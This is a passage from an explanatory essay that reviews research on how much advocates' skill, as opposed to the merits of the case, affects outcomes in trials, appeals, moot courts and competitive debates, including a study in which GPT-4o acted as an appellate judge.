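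Most of this research is about sympathy and prejudice, not lawyers. It is reasonable to expect that a lawyer's skill also has more effect when the evidence is doubtful, and the results for hard-to-prove charges in Austin point that way. But unlike the other influences, such as a defendant's job, a good lawyer can change the evidence, for example by finding a new witness who turns a strong prosecution case into a doubtful one.

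### Varying the lawyers and the evidence in a mock trial

An experimenter can avoid the problems with ratings by choosing the evidence and the lawyers' behavior separately, so that a strong case can't make its lawyer look better. In *Decision-making in civil litigation*, Wood, DeVault and colleagues (2019) showed each of 446 people one of eight versions of a video of a mock civil trial. The plaintiff's evidence was either strong or ambiguous, and the researchers made each side's lawyer either credible or not credible, partly through details such as gaudy ties and flashy watches.

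The effect of a credible plaintiff's lawyer depended on both the evidence and the opposing lawyer (a three-way interaction). The lawyer's credibility helped the plaintiff win on liability in two of the four situations.

| Plaintiff's evidence | Defense lawyer | Did a credible plaintiff's lawyer win more often? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Not credible | Yes |
| Strong | Credible | No reported difference |
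| Ambiguous | Not credible | No reported difference |
| Ambiguous | Credible | Yes |

When the evidence was strong, a credible lawyer helped the plaintiff only if the other side's lawyer lacked credibility, but when it was ambiguous, only if the other side's lawyer was also credible.

Neither theory predicts this. In the additive model, a credible lawyer should help in all four situations, but least where the plaintiff already has strong evidence and a weak opposing lawyer. Under the liberation hypothesis, credibility should matter whenever the evidence is ambiguous, whoever is on the other side. One could speculate after the fact that a credible defense lawyer makes the doubts about ambiguous evidence seem serious, so the plaintiff needs an equally credible lawyer to answer them. That would explain the second result but not the first.

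The pattern may be partly chance. With 446 people and eight versions, about 56 people saw each version, so two versions had to differ by around 19 percentage points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. Credibility could have helped by 10 points in all four situations, and the study could easily have detected the effect in only two. It is safer to conclude that the plaintiff's lawyer affected some verdicts on liability even when the evidence was strong, which contradicts a strict reading of the liberation hypothesis.

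The lawyer's influence was clearer on other questions. The lawyer's credibility affected how much money participants awarded, and how likely they thought it was that the defendant had caused the harm, more than the evidence did. Wood reports in the earlier dissertation on the experiment that a credible plaintiff's lawyer was more likely to get at least the full amount requested. This influence makes sense for damages, because jurors have little to guide them when they turn an injury into a sum of money. It is more worrying for causation, which is a question of fact.

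These results don't establish that lawyers generally matter more than evidence, because the comparison depends on how far apart the researchers set the two versions of each. A lawyer designed to seem untrustworthy probably differs more from a credible one than two ordinary lawyers differ from each other, while ambiguous evidence is closer to strong evidence than no evidence would be. Credibility is also only one part of skill. The researchers supplied the evidence for both versions of the plaintiff's lawyer, so neither could investigate, as Turner did when he went looking for a grocer.

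The lawyer's credibility had more influence on the participants who most enjoyed thinking hard. Wood and colleagues had expected the opposite, because judging the speaker is easier than judging the argument. They suggest that jurors treat a lawyer's credibility as evidence. That can be sensible in real life, where an honest lawyer may be reluctant to overstate a bad case. But in this experiment the researchers decided which lawyers would seem credible, so credibility did not indicate which side was right.

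## Checking verdicts against the known truth

Ratings of the evidence measure merit at best, and the side with the stronger evidence can still be wrong. Gould, Carrano and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Erroneous Convictions*, rated the prosecution's evidence in 460 American cases where the defendant was innocent. On a three-grade scale, they gave it the middle grade or higher in about 70 percent of the cases and the top grade in a fifth. A researcher who relied on the evidence alone would have attributed a correct acquittal in one of those cases to the defense lawyer's skill.

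Researchers can check verdicts against the truth in two settings. In some criminal cases, proof of innocence turns up after police have charged someone, and in laboratory studies the experimenter writes the facts of the case.

### Innocent people, convicted and cleared

All 460 defendants faced state charges for violent felonies. Of these, 260 were convicted and later exonerated. The other 200 were "near misses," defendants freed by a dismissal or an acquittal before any conviction. Gould and colleagues counted a defendant as innocent only if an official or a juror had acknowledged the defendant's innocence and there was also convincing evidence of it, such as a DNA test or another person's conviction for the crime.

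Earlier books on wrongful convictions listed what those cases had in common but didn't check whether the same things happened in near misses, where innocent people were charged but not convicted. Some of them did. False confessions, for example, occurred in 14 percent of the wrongful convictions and 22 percent of the near misses. Errors like this may explain why innocent people are charged, but they don't explain which of them are convicted.

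Ten factors did separate the groups after adjustment for the others. The table shows how much each changed the chance that a case was a wrongful conviction rather than a near miss.

| Factor | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Strong defense case | −24 |
| Strong prosecution case | −25 |
| Victim or eyewitness lied in identifying the defendant | −20 |
| Prosecution withheld evidence | +19 |
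| Defendant had a criminal record | +19 |
| Someone other than an eyewitness lied | +16 |
| Error in the forensic evidence | +14 |
| Relative testified for the defense | +13 |
| State's use of the death penalty, lowest to highest | +27 |
| Defendant's age, from 14 to 76 | −65 |

The 24 points for a strong defense depend partly on the mix of 260 and 200 cases, which reflects how many of each the researchers found. The underlying odds are a better guide, and they put a strong defense about 180 Elo points above a weak one, with a plausible range from 20 to 340.

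Oddly, innocent defendants were *less* likely to be convicted when the prosecution's evidence against them was strong. A panel of criminal justice professionals who reviewed 39 of the cases suggested that prosecutors who feel sure of a suspect but lack proof may turn to unreliable informants or overlook evidence that helps the defense. The way the cases were selected seems at least as likely an explanation. The researchers relied heavily on newspapers to find near misses, and a weak charge dropped within a week seldom makes the news. Officials may also admit a mistaken conviction more readily when the case against the defendant was weak. Gould and colleagues considered this last possibility but doubted it, because proof of innocence that emerges after the trial probably matters more to officials than the original evidence.

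### What made a defense strong

The defense rating describes the evidence on the defendant's side, only some of which reflects the lawyer's work. In one near miss, a lawyer traced his client's work records from a seasonal job and documented the client's drive home on the night of the crime, confirming each stop with receipts and store clerks. In one wrongful conviction, a lawyer suggested to his client what might have happened in the victim's apartment, and those suggestions became the basis for a false confession.

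Even a skilled lawyer cannot find receipts to support an alibi if the defendant was at home in bed. The defense had physical evidence for an alibi in 24 percent of the near misses and 5 percent of the wrongful convictions. Relatives testified in 25 percent of the near misses and 52 percent of the wrongful convictions, probably because many of the convicted defendants had nobody else to call, rather than because the testimony hurt them. A summary of the journal version, *Predicting Erroneous Convictions* (Gould and Leo, 2014), lists "inadequate representation" among the factors, but a rating of the evidence cannot establish that the representation was inadequate.

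The researchers' defense ratings also favor the near misses. If a court convicted the defendant at trial, they counted only the evidence the defense had presented there. If prosecutors dropped the charges, they counted everything the defense had gathered by then, which could include the discovery that ended the case. But they left such discoveries out when they rated the prosecution's evidence. Part of the 180 points may therefore reflect only that defendants go free when someone on their side finds proof in time.

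Gould and colleagues report that the type of defense lawyer made no significant difference. In their unadjusted figures, however, public defenders represented 73 percent of the wrongly convicted and 61 percent of the near misses, a statistically significant difference. But the type of lawyer was unknown in more than a third of the cases, and defendants with public defenders are poor, which disadvantages them in other ways.

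The two groups also come from different periods. About 72 percent of the wrongful convictions were for crimes committed before 1990, compared with 19 percent of the near misses. Error-free DNA evidence was available in 25 percent of the near misses and 3 percent of the wrongful convictions. The researchers adjusted for whether a case came before or after 1989, the first year that DNA cleared a convicted prisoner, but DNA testing took much longer than a year to become routine.

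Researchers can study only the wrongful convictions that have been discovered, and most of those are for murder and rape, where DNA is more often available and long sentences give people a reason to keep investigating. A larger limitation is that the study includes no guilty defendants, so it can't show whether a strong defense helps the innocent more than the guilty. If it helps both by the same 180 points, strong defenses make acquittals more common without better separating the innocent from the guilty.

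### Law students who had to buy their facts

In a laboratory, researchers can give some advocates the better case and others the worse one. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in a case about a tavern fight. Adams had stabbed his friend Zemp with a piece of glass after Zemp knocked him down, and the dispute was whether Adams acted in self-defense. The students bought facts from the experimenter in five rounds, at a rising price, and then chose which to pass on to the judge. Eight other law students had already rated which side each fact favored, so the experimenters could set the share of facts that helped a student's side at 25, 50 or 75 percent.

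Half the students were partisans, who represented one man and expected to earn more if he won. The rest were neutral and were told to help the judge reach a fair decision. Partisans who believed their opponent was also a partisan bought an average of 27.5 facts when only a quarter of them helped their side, and 17 when three-quarters did. Neutral students bought about 19 to 24 whatever they found. The difference between partisans and neutrals was statistically significant only when the facts mostly hurt the student's side.

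In Chen's model of litigation, the side with the stronger case works harder when the loser pays the winner's legal costs. The opposite happened among Lind's students, who had no costs to recover. They seem to have stopped searching once they thought they had enough to win.

The extra searching changed what the judge would have heard. When the facts split 25 to 75, two partisans together presented a split of about 36 to 64, while two neutral students passed on almost exactly what they had found. The difference in how many facts the partisans bought accounts for nearly all of this shift. The partisan with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts, of which a quarter, about 7, would help him. His opponent bought 17, of which three-quarters, about 13, would help. If each presented only the helpful facts, the split would be 35 to 65. If a judge's verdicts followed the share of facts on each side, the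 better case's lead would fall from about 190 Elo points to about 100, even though neither advocate was more skilled.

Lind and colleagues see some value in a system that makes the losing side look harder, because the first facts that turn up may be unrepresentative. But the students with the weaker side searched harder whether or not their first facts were misleading, so where those facts were accurate, the judge would have got a less accurate picture. Pairs of every kind presented about 18 to 20 different facts, so partisans didn't bring out more overall.

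Pairing a partisan student with a neutral one shows what may happen when only one side has a partisan advocate. Evenly split facts reached the judge as 60 to 40 in the partisan's favor, and a 75 to 25 split became 88 to 12. These figures come from pairing students afterward, because the purported opponent wasn't always present. No judge gave a verdict, so the experiment measured how much the advocates shifted the balance of evidence, not how often the wrong side won.

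Lawyers can also change the evidence by talking to witnesses. In two other experiments, 103 people watched a film of a fight, discussed it with a lawyer and testified a week later. Those whose lawyer was acting for one side tended to shade their testimony away from what the film showed and toward his client's side, and this influenced listeners who had not seen the film. But partisan lawyers who scored low on Machiavellianism, a measure of willingness to manipulate others, often ended up with testimony that hurt their clients.

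*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2010) compares the two kinds of procedure in the laboratory. Sometimes the decisive fact never comes out under either procedure. What a judge should conclude from silence is then the issue, and it is also central to the economic theory of advocacy. A related paper, *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000), uses experimental data to test the economist Hyun Song Shin's prediction that adversarial and inquisitorial procedures will respond to the missing fact in systematically different ways.

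### When opposing parties bring out the truth

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a judge can learn the truth from people who care only about winning. In their model, the parties can withhold facts, but anything they present is verifiable, so they can mislead only by omission.

A sophisticated judge may not need to hear from two parties. If she knows what evidence a party could have, she can assume he would have shown her anything that helped him and treat whatever he leaves out as bad for him. A party with fairly good evidence then has to present it to avoid being mistaken for one with terrible evidence. The same reasoning applies to parties with successively weaker evidence, until hardly anyone gains by hiding anything.

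A naive judge believes what she is shown and draws no conclusions from what is missing, so a single party can easily fool her. Competition can prevent this if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. An omission that pushes the judge too far in one direction hurts the other party, who then has a reason to supply the missing fact. Under Gentzkow and Kamenica's more general condition, at least one party must want the judge to know the truth, whatever it is.

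In this ideal case, the true side always wins and eloquence doesn't affect the verdict. Each advocate needs only enough skill to find the facts that help their side and present them to the judge. That would fit studies of lawyers, in which having a lawyer at all often matters more than having a better one.

The result depends on the judge being able to check what she is told. Vaccari (2023) points out that the parties are reliable when the consequences of misreporting are severe enough to deter it, but that often they aren't. Some designs for AI debate use verified quotations for this reason. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when presenting evidence is burdensome, each party may reveal less because it expects others to reveal more, and adding a party can leave the judge worse off.

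### When one side can't produce its evidence

Suppose a landlord sues 100 tenants for a month's rent. Fifty have paid and were given receipts, and the other fifty haven't paid. The landlord shows the judge the leases, which prove that the rent was due. His account book shows who paid, but he leaves it at home. The judge is naive and rules on what she sees.

If every tenant who paid brings a receipt, the judge decides all 100 cases correctly. The landlord's omission does no damage because the tenants it would hurt can correct it. But if 20 of the 50 tenants who paid have lost their receipts or don't realize they should bring them, the judge rules against those 20 as well. Her accuracy falls to 80 percent, and every mistake is against a tenant who was telling the truth. The two sides' interests are as opposed as before and nobody has lied, but these tenants can't show that they paid.

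A lawyer who got copies of 15 of the missing receipts would raise the judge's accuracy to 95 percent. A more experienced judge who knew that the landlord kept an account book could do even better by asking why he hadn't brought it, since a landlord who hadn't been paid would be glad to show her the blank entry. Representation may have made so little difference in Greiner and Pattanayak's unemployment appeals partly because the judge already had the documents.

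The less evidence one party finds relative to the other, the more it can bias a judge's award. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a judge who relies on the most favorable piece of evidence from each party with one who takes the average of a neutral sample. Suppose each piece of evidence about an injury suggests damages between $0 and $100,000, with every figure equally likely, and the right award is $50,000. If each party finds nine pieces, the plaintiff's highest figure will be $90,000 on average and the defendant's lowest will be $10,000, so a judge who averages the two will award $50,000 on average. If the defendant finds only three pieces, his lowest figure will average $25,000, and the average award will rise to $57,500.

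A neutral investigator's average would center on $50,000 however many pieces of evidence she found. But she usually knows less about the dispute than the parties do, so she may find fewer pieces, and her estimate may be further off in any one case. Kobayashi and Froeb conclude that neither system is always better.

*The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds that adversarial procedure can deliver any given level of justice at a lower social cost, but that each side's wealth limits how much it can investigate. A poor defendant is therefore more likely to be the side with less evidence. Judge-led procedure may still be better in the model, because the state controls all spending on investigation.

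## Judging legal argument in appeals and moot courts

Appeal courts normally take the facts from the trial record, so the two sides argue mainly about what the law requires. Lawyers usually can't win by finding a new witness, as they could at trial. Trained judges read written arguments from both sides and can look up the statutes and earlier decisions themselves. If advocates' skill still affects the results, it must do so through argument rather than new evidence. But appeals don't provide a known right answer to check the results against. Where the law is unclear, the right answer is partly whatever the judges decide it is, so appeals can only test how well judges respond to legal merit.

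### Justice Blackmun's grades

Harry Blackmun, who sat on the US Supreme Court from 1970 to 1994, privately graded the lawyers who argued before him. Johnson, Wahlbeck and Spriggs (2006), in *The Influence of Oral Arguments on the U.S. Supreme Court*, compared these grades with the justices' votes. The better a lawyer's grade, the more likely the justices were to vote for that lawyer's side.

Blackmun may have given better grades to lawyers he agreed with. To allow for this, Johnson and colleagues adjusted for how well his ideology matched each lawyer's side. They used his ideology score for lawyers on the conservative side and the same score with its sign reversed for lawyers on the liberal side. In *More on the Persuasiveness of Oral Arguments* (The Monkey Cage, 2012), the political scientist Jeffrey Lax objected that, within each side, this measure changes only as Blackmun's views change,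 so it treats all lawyers on the liberal side at a given time as equally liberal. If Blackmun marked down the most liberal of them, the grades would still partly reflect ideology even after the adjustment.

Lax's main worry is that Blackmun's grades, like ratings of trial lawyers, partly reflect the strength of the case. If all lawyers were equally good and oral argument never changed a vote, but the lawyer whose case was 200 Elo points stronger always sounded better and so got the higher grade, that lawyer would still win 76 percent of the time. Strong cases may also attract better lawyers, who would then deserve their higher grades even if their skill wasn't why they won.

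Johnson and colleagues replied to this objection in a footnote. They said that the Supreme Court takes difficult cases, in which neither side is clearly better, and that leaving out the facts of each case let them cover every area of law. Lax agrees that the cases are difficult but doubts that they are perfectly balanced, and he is right that this doubt rules out a causal conclusion. His criticism doesn't show that argument is useless, though, and he suggests that a good lawyer might win votes by making a position clearer and so less risky for a justice to adopt.

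### Newcomers to the court

In *Attorney Expertise, Litigant Success, and Judicial Decisionmaking*, Haire, Hartley and Lindquist (1999) measured lawyers by their experience instead of a judge's opinion. They studied 285 product liability appeals in the federal appeals courts between 1982 and 1993, most from cases in which an injured person sued a company. For each side, they counted how often its most experienced lawyer had appeared before the same court. The table shows how often the side that brought the appeal won.

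| Side that appealed | All its appeals | Lawyer more experienced than opponent | Lawyer less experienced than opponent | Lawyer new to the court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | 37% | 39% | 37% | 24% |
| Defendant | 37% | 39% | 41% | 30% |

Having more experience than the opposing lawyer made almost no difference, but having no experience seems to have hurt. The 37 percent success rate for plaintiffs includes the newcomers' cases. If newcomers represented about 35 percent of the plaintiffs who appealed, the same share as among all plaintiffs, then the other plaintiffs won about 44 percent of their appeals. That puts newcomers about 160 Elo points behind the other plaintiffs' lawyers.

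Haire and colleagues also analyzed 841 votes by individual judges, adjusting for the judge's politics, the trial court's ruling and several features of the claim. Plaintiffs did about 150 points worse when their lawyer was a newcomer, with a plausible range of roughly 45 to 250. Defendants did only about 18 points worse with a newcomer, which could easily be chance. Defendants also seemed to do about 70 points worse when their lawyer didn't specialize in a relevant field, but that result is close to statistical significance only on a one-sided test. The same analysis puts the effect of the trial court's ruling at over 1,000 points. That figure is hard to believe when appellants win 37 percent of the time, and it may be a misprint.

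Newcomers may lose more often because they bring worse appeals. Among plaintiffs who appealed, 22.5 percent of those represented by a newcomer faced a dispute over whether they had sued in time, compared with 15.9 percent of the others. Even if all the extra disputed claims were hopeless, they would explain only about 3 percentage points of the 20-point difference in win rates, but newcomers may misjudge other weaknesses too. Knowing when to advise a client not to appeal is a valuable skill that experienced lawyers can offer, but it isn't advocate skill in the sense used here because it changes which cases reach the court rather than who wins them.

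Haire and colleagues call this a threshold effect. It resembles the large gap between tenants with and without lawyers and the smaller one between qualified lawyers. They contrast it with Kevin McGuire's 1995 study of the Supreme Court, in which the more experienced lawyer tended to win. The courts may differ, but years of experience may also be too crude a measure to detect moderate differences in skill. Haire and colleagues used only published decisions, where they suspect the lawyers are more evenly matched than usual.

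### The same briefs, with a different law

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked US federal judges to decide a fictional appeal at the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. They varied the law and the defendant but kept the lawyers' arguments almost constant.

A general had sent weapons, fuel and officers to an allied army in Bosnia, knowing that it was killing civilians. The two sides agreed on these facts, and that he hadn't directed his help specifically at the crimes. They disagreed only about whether aiding and abetting requires such "specific direction." If it does, the general goes free; otherwise, his conviction stands. The tribunal's statute doesn't define the term.

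Each judge was randomly given one of two earlier decisions from the same appeals chamber. One described aiding and abetting as help specifically directed at a crime, and the other rejected that requirement. Both were weak precedents for this case, because the first had mentioned the point only while defining a different offense and the second concerned an officer who had helped members of his own army. The researchers also varied the general's background and attitude, which have no bearing on whether he was guilty of aiding and abetting. For some judges, he was a Croat who regretted the bloodshed and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. For others, he was a Serb who had told the trial court that he only regretted that too few of Serbia's enemies had died.

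Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The experiment's *Online Appendix* (2026) prints each judge's decision and reasons, and the table shows how many judges upheld the conviction.

| Defendant | Precedent favored the defense | Precedent favored the prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | 3 of 6 | 4 of 11 |
| Unsympathetic | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 |

Judges upheld the conviction in 87 percent of decisions about the unsympathetic general and 41 percent of decisions about the sympathetic one, a difference of about 390 Elo points. Because there were only 32 decisions, the true gap could plausibly be from about 15 to 75 percentage points. In three cases, the judge entered an acquittal but wrote reasons for upholding the conviction. Correcting those apparent slips reduces the gap from 45 points to 40.

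The precedent made no detectable difference. Judges upheld 61 percent of the convictions when it favored the prosecution and 64 percent when it favored the defense. By chance, more of the judges with the prosecution's precedent also had the sympathetic general. Comparing judges who had the same general gives an average effect of about 6 points in the expected direction, but the margin of error is about 30 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a substantial effect.

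In their written reasons, however, 20 of the 32 judges discussed the precedent, and none gave the general's character as a ground for the decision. One mentioned the Croat's remorse, but only to dismiss it. Eleven judges discussed the precedent that favored the prosecution. Eight of them followed it, and the three who didn't all had the sympathetic general. Some judges seem to have decided first and then found legal reasons, although three judges are too few to be sure.

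The briefs differed between the two generals' cases. The Croat's lawyers added a paragraph about his regret, and the prosecution added one about the Serb's public statements and urged the court to make an example of him. Real lawyers would do the same, but this means some of the gap may come from how the lawyers used the defendant's character in their arguments, not from the character alone.

At least some of the judges considered legal merit. Nine discussed the precedent for the defense, and seven of them rejected it, several for the respectable legal reason that the tribunal had mentioned specific direction only in passing. A weak precedent should have a small effect, so the experiment is better evidence that irrelevant facts influenced the judges than that relevant law didn't.

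### Stronger precedents and a car accident

In a later version, *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020) gave the appeal to 299 judges in seven countries. Outside the United States, some judges got a much stronger precedent, a disguised version of the real decision on which the researchers had based the case. It had the same facts and favored the defendant. The effect of precedent was still barely detectable, and probably smaller than the effect of the general's character.

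This is harder to explain away, but about three-quarters of the judges came from civil-law countries, where no formal rule requires courts to follow precedent. The legal question was also unusually close. The precedent favoring the prosecution was a decision in which another panel of the same tribunal had rejected the reasoning of the real case. Sympathy can more easily influence a decision when the tribunal's own panels have disagreed.

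In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. The effect of sympathy didn't appear, and the law again had at best a weak effect. Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, review the few experiments that directly test the effect of law and call it "puzzlingly weak." Spamann helped run several of those experiments, so other researchers need to repeat the finding with other kinds of cases. None of the judges faced an appeal or public criticism, either of which might make a judge more careful to follow the law in a real case.

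### GPT-4o as the judge

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the war crimes appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and the general's character didn't, the opposite of the result with human judges. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, ran the experiment with 91 students from elite American law schools, who, much like the model, responded to the law and not to sympathy.

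In a blog post, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran describe trying to make GPT-4o decide more like a human judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they explicitly told it to consider sympathy. The model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. They suggest that this tendency is deeply embedded in the model's architecture, but a few failed prompts can't show that. The tendency could come from training instead, and different training might change it.

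They see the result as a limitation of AI. If experienced judges are better at judging than students, a model that decides like a student presumably lacks something. But this argument works only if the judges had good reasons to depart from the law, and in this experiment they don't seem to have had them. The judges seem to have responded to the general's politics and remorse, which might reasonably affect his sentence but not whether he was guilty.

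GPT-4o's respect for precedent isn't clearly a strength either. Most of the human judges who discussed the defense's precedent had sensible reasons for giving it little weight. A judge that follows weak precedents too readily may miss other parts of legal merit, and an advocate who is good at choosing quotations might exploit that. Posner and Saran didn't vary the quality of the briefs, so their experiment doesn't measure how easily a better advocate could sway the model.

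In a second experiment, which Posner described in an April 2026 lecture, human and AI judges had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. The AI models' advantage is easier to assess here than in the first experiment, because avoiding factual and legal errors is better even if one thinks judges should sometimes bend the rules.

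### What a moot court rewards

In a moot court, law students argue a fictional appeal. The organizers write the facts and usually pick a legal question on which both sides have good arguments. The students write briefs, then speak before a panel of lawyers, academics or judges, who interrupt them with questions. Many competitions have each team argue both sides in different rounds. Panels typically score how well the speakers know the law and the record, organize their arguments, answer questions and present themselves. The team with the higher score wins, even if a real court would have ruled for the other side.

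This kind of moot ranks advocates by skill because its rules are designed to. The organizers try to make having the better legal case worth zero Elo points. Their success would not be evidence of how much skill matters in real appeals, where judges are supposed to reward the better case.

A panel that tries to ignore the merits may still be more impressed by the team with the easier side, as Blackmun may have been. Organizers could check this in their results, because many teams argue the same problem. If the appellants won 60 out of 100 rounds, their side's advantage would seem to be about 70 points, though the plausible range would be from almost zero to about 145.

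There seems to be little controlled research on how often one side of a moot problem wins, or on whether different panels would give the same performance similar scores. Without research on panel agreement, it is hard to know how much of a team's ranking reflects its skill and how much depends on which panel it got. Organizers could find out fairly cheaply by filming some rounds and having several panels score them separately.

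## Judging competitive debates

Competitive debates resemble moot courts, except that teams don't argue points of law. The organizers announce a motion, usually about policy or values, and assign each team a side. A judge or panel then decides who argued best. Debating circuits have recorded the results of tens of thousands of these rounds, so they offer far more data on advocate skill than moots do.

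### Sides by lot, judges without opinions

At the World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC), each debate has four teams of two people, with two teams for the motion and two against. Under WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023), teams learn the motion and their side 15 minutes before the debate starts, and they can't go online or consult a coach in that time. Each debater speaks for seven minutes, and the judges then rank the teams from first to fourth.

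These rules remove most of the problems in studies of lawyers. Strong teams can't choose the easier side, no case settles before the judges hear it, and everyone gets the same time to prepare. Years of coaching still affect results, but they do so by making debaters more skilled.

Judges at the World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC) must decide as a hypothetical "ordinary intelligent voter" would. This voter reads newspapers but no specialist literature, and has no opinion on the motion. WUDC explains that results would otherwise depend on who happened to be judging. *Judge Training*, from the World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC) for younger debaters, likewise tells judges to set aside their personal opinions.

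The same instruction makes debating a poor test of truth. Suppose a debater claims that a carbon tax cut one country's emissions by 40 percent, and an economist on the panel knows the true figure is 4 percent. She is supposed to ignore what she knows unless the claim is wildly implausible or contradicts common knowledge. The other teams may suspect the number is wrong but can't look it up. Judges do have to discount fallacies and empty appeals to emotion, so the quality of the reasoning still counts.

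### How well ratings predict results

Elo ratings are designed for two contestants, so they need some adapting for a debate with four teams. Kumar, Goekjian and Coates, in *Introducing Elo Ratings in British Parliamentary Debating*, propose counting it as six contests, one for each pair of teams. A team that comes second has then won two contests and lost one. In four of the six contests the teams are on opposite sides, so the merits of the motion may affect the result. In the other two they are on the same side, so neither team can owe its win to having the better side. (Their tasks still differ a little, because the team that speaks later has to find new arguments.)

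Hua (2017), in *The Swiss Tournament Model*, estimated the strength of American high-school policy debate teams from about 26,000 rounds, using a formula equivalent to Elo's. Most teams were mediocre and a few were extremely strong. The distribution of strength looked roughly lognormal, with a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale. In such a distribution, a team at the 90th percentile is about 450 Elo points above one at the 10th and would beat it 93 percent of the time.

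The same gap between lawyers was about 42 points in Austin and 70 in Las Vegas. Hua compared only the shapes of the curves. Some of the 450 points must be luck, because the average team debated fewer than 20 rounds a season, but luck probably doesn't explain most of the difference. Schools let beginners compete, while courts and defenders' offices screen their lawyers. Unlike court judges, debate judges are also trying to reward skill.

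Ratings also predict new results fairly well. *Expanded Methodology and Accuracy of DebateDrills's LD Rankings* (Bovenzi, 2021) tested Elo forecasts at three tournaments in Lincoln-Douglas debate, an American one-on-one format. The forecasts improved on a coin toss by about as much as FiveThirtyEight's typical sports forecast does. Bovenzi was writing for the coaching company that publishes the ratings, so an outside check would be more convincing.

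A rating measures skill less accurately when debaters choose their own topics. On the website Debate.org, whoever started a debate picked the topic, so a user who kept choosing easy positions could earn a high rating without being especially skilled. In *Measuring Online Debaters’ Persuasive Skill from Text over Time*, Luu, Tan and Smith (2019) found that most voters favored the debater they already agreed with. To measure persuasion better, the researchers counted a vote only if the voter had previously disagreed with the position of the debater they voted for.

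There is much less evidence on how often tournament judges agree. *Summary for Debaters*, an analysis of 337 tournaments between 2020 and 2024, describes "considerable randomness" in their decisions, but its evidence is indirect and it doesn't give a rate of agreement. The marks that judges gave individual speakers in the early rounds predicted the knockout rounds better than the teams' rankings did, probably because marks also show how close each debate was. In a simulation of a tournament like WUDC 2024, one team that deserved to reach the knockout rounds missed them more than 40 percent of the time, even with unbiased judges. The draw caused some of those misses, so the figure doesn't measure how often judges disagree.

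American elimination rounds could provide a better measure of how often judges disagree, because their panels record split votes such as 2–1. Counting the splits would be easy, but these rounds tend to match strong teams with each other, so judges would probably disagree more than usual.

### How far the side matters

The people who write tournament motions try to find topics with good arguments on both sides. When they fail, one side should win more often, and this imbalance is the closest thing in debating to an effect of case merit.

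*Winning on the Merits* (Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2017) covers 118 debates from Intelligence Squared U.S., a series of public debates between invited experts. The side supporting the motion won 60 of them, or 50.8 percent, which is an advantage of about 6 Elo points. With so few debates, the true advantage could be anywhere from about 55 points against the supporters to 70 in their favor.

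Even a precise average near zero wouldn't show that merit is unimportant. If half the motions favored the supporters by 200 points and half favored the opponents by 200, each side would still win about half the debates. As with moot problems, organizers could use their own results to measure how much a single motion favors one side, since every room in a round debates the same motion.

If one side wins more often, it doesn't necessarily have the better case. Debaters have 15 minutes to prepare, so the side whose arguments are quicker to think of may have an advantage. Judges may also find it hard to set aside their own opinions.

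### Strong arguments in front of an audience

The audience at an Intelligence Squared debate votes before and after the debate, and the side that gains the most votes wins. Wang and colleagues tried to work out how much these results depended on the strength of the arguments and how much on the debaters' language.

The researchers' software first divided each transcript into topics, about 14 per debate. In a debate on abolishing the death penalty, for example, one topic might be the execution of innocent people. The model treats every topic as either strong or weak for each side and infers these labels itself. It starts with a guess, for example that a topic is strong for the side that uses it more. It then estimates which features of language, such as questions or the word "we," go with winning on strong topics and which on weak ones. It uses those estimates to improve the labels, then repeats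 both steps until little changes. For a new debate, the model finds the labels most favorable to each side in turn and predicts a win for the side with the higher score.

The model correctly predicted the winners of 87 of the 118 debates (74 percent), compared with 78 (66 percent) for a standard method that used the same features of language without the labels. This gain depends partly on the starting guess for the labels, because the model got only 80 or 81 debates right when the researchers started from random labels. Results from the different starting guesses did not differ significantly, but 118 debates are too few to rule out a difference.

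This model labels a topic "strong" if debaters discuss it the way winners tend to. To check these labels against human judgment, Wang and colleagues asked three readers to judge the topics in 20 debates without telling them who had won. The readers rated 44 percent of the winners' topics as strong, compared with 30 percent of the losers', which supports the idea that winners had better material. But the readers often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also read the arguments as the debaters had made them, so a good debater could have made a weak topic look strong, just as a good lawyer can change how strong the evidence looks.

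Winners were also better at choosing topics. When they changed the subject, they moved to a topic that was strong for them 61 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for losers. Steering the discussion this way takes skill, but the model counts the result as strong content. The eight-point improvement in prediction therefore doesn't measure the share of debates decided by merit.

The model's predictive accuracy is even weaker evidence of truth. If a false statistic won over the audience, the model would learn to treat similar arguments as strong, and its predictions would improve. Counting gains in votes also skews the results, because a side that starts with 20 percent of the audience has many more people to win over than one that starts with 70 percent, regardless of which side is right.

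### Debaters who start to believe their side

A judge who can't check the facts may look for signs that an advocate is sincere. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, tested whether arguing for a side changes what debaters believe. They surveyed 473 debaters at four international tournaments that assigned sides at random.

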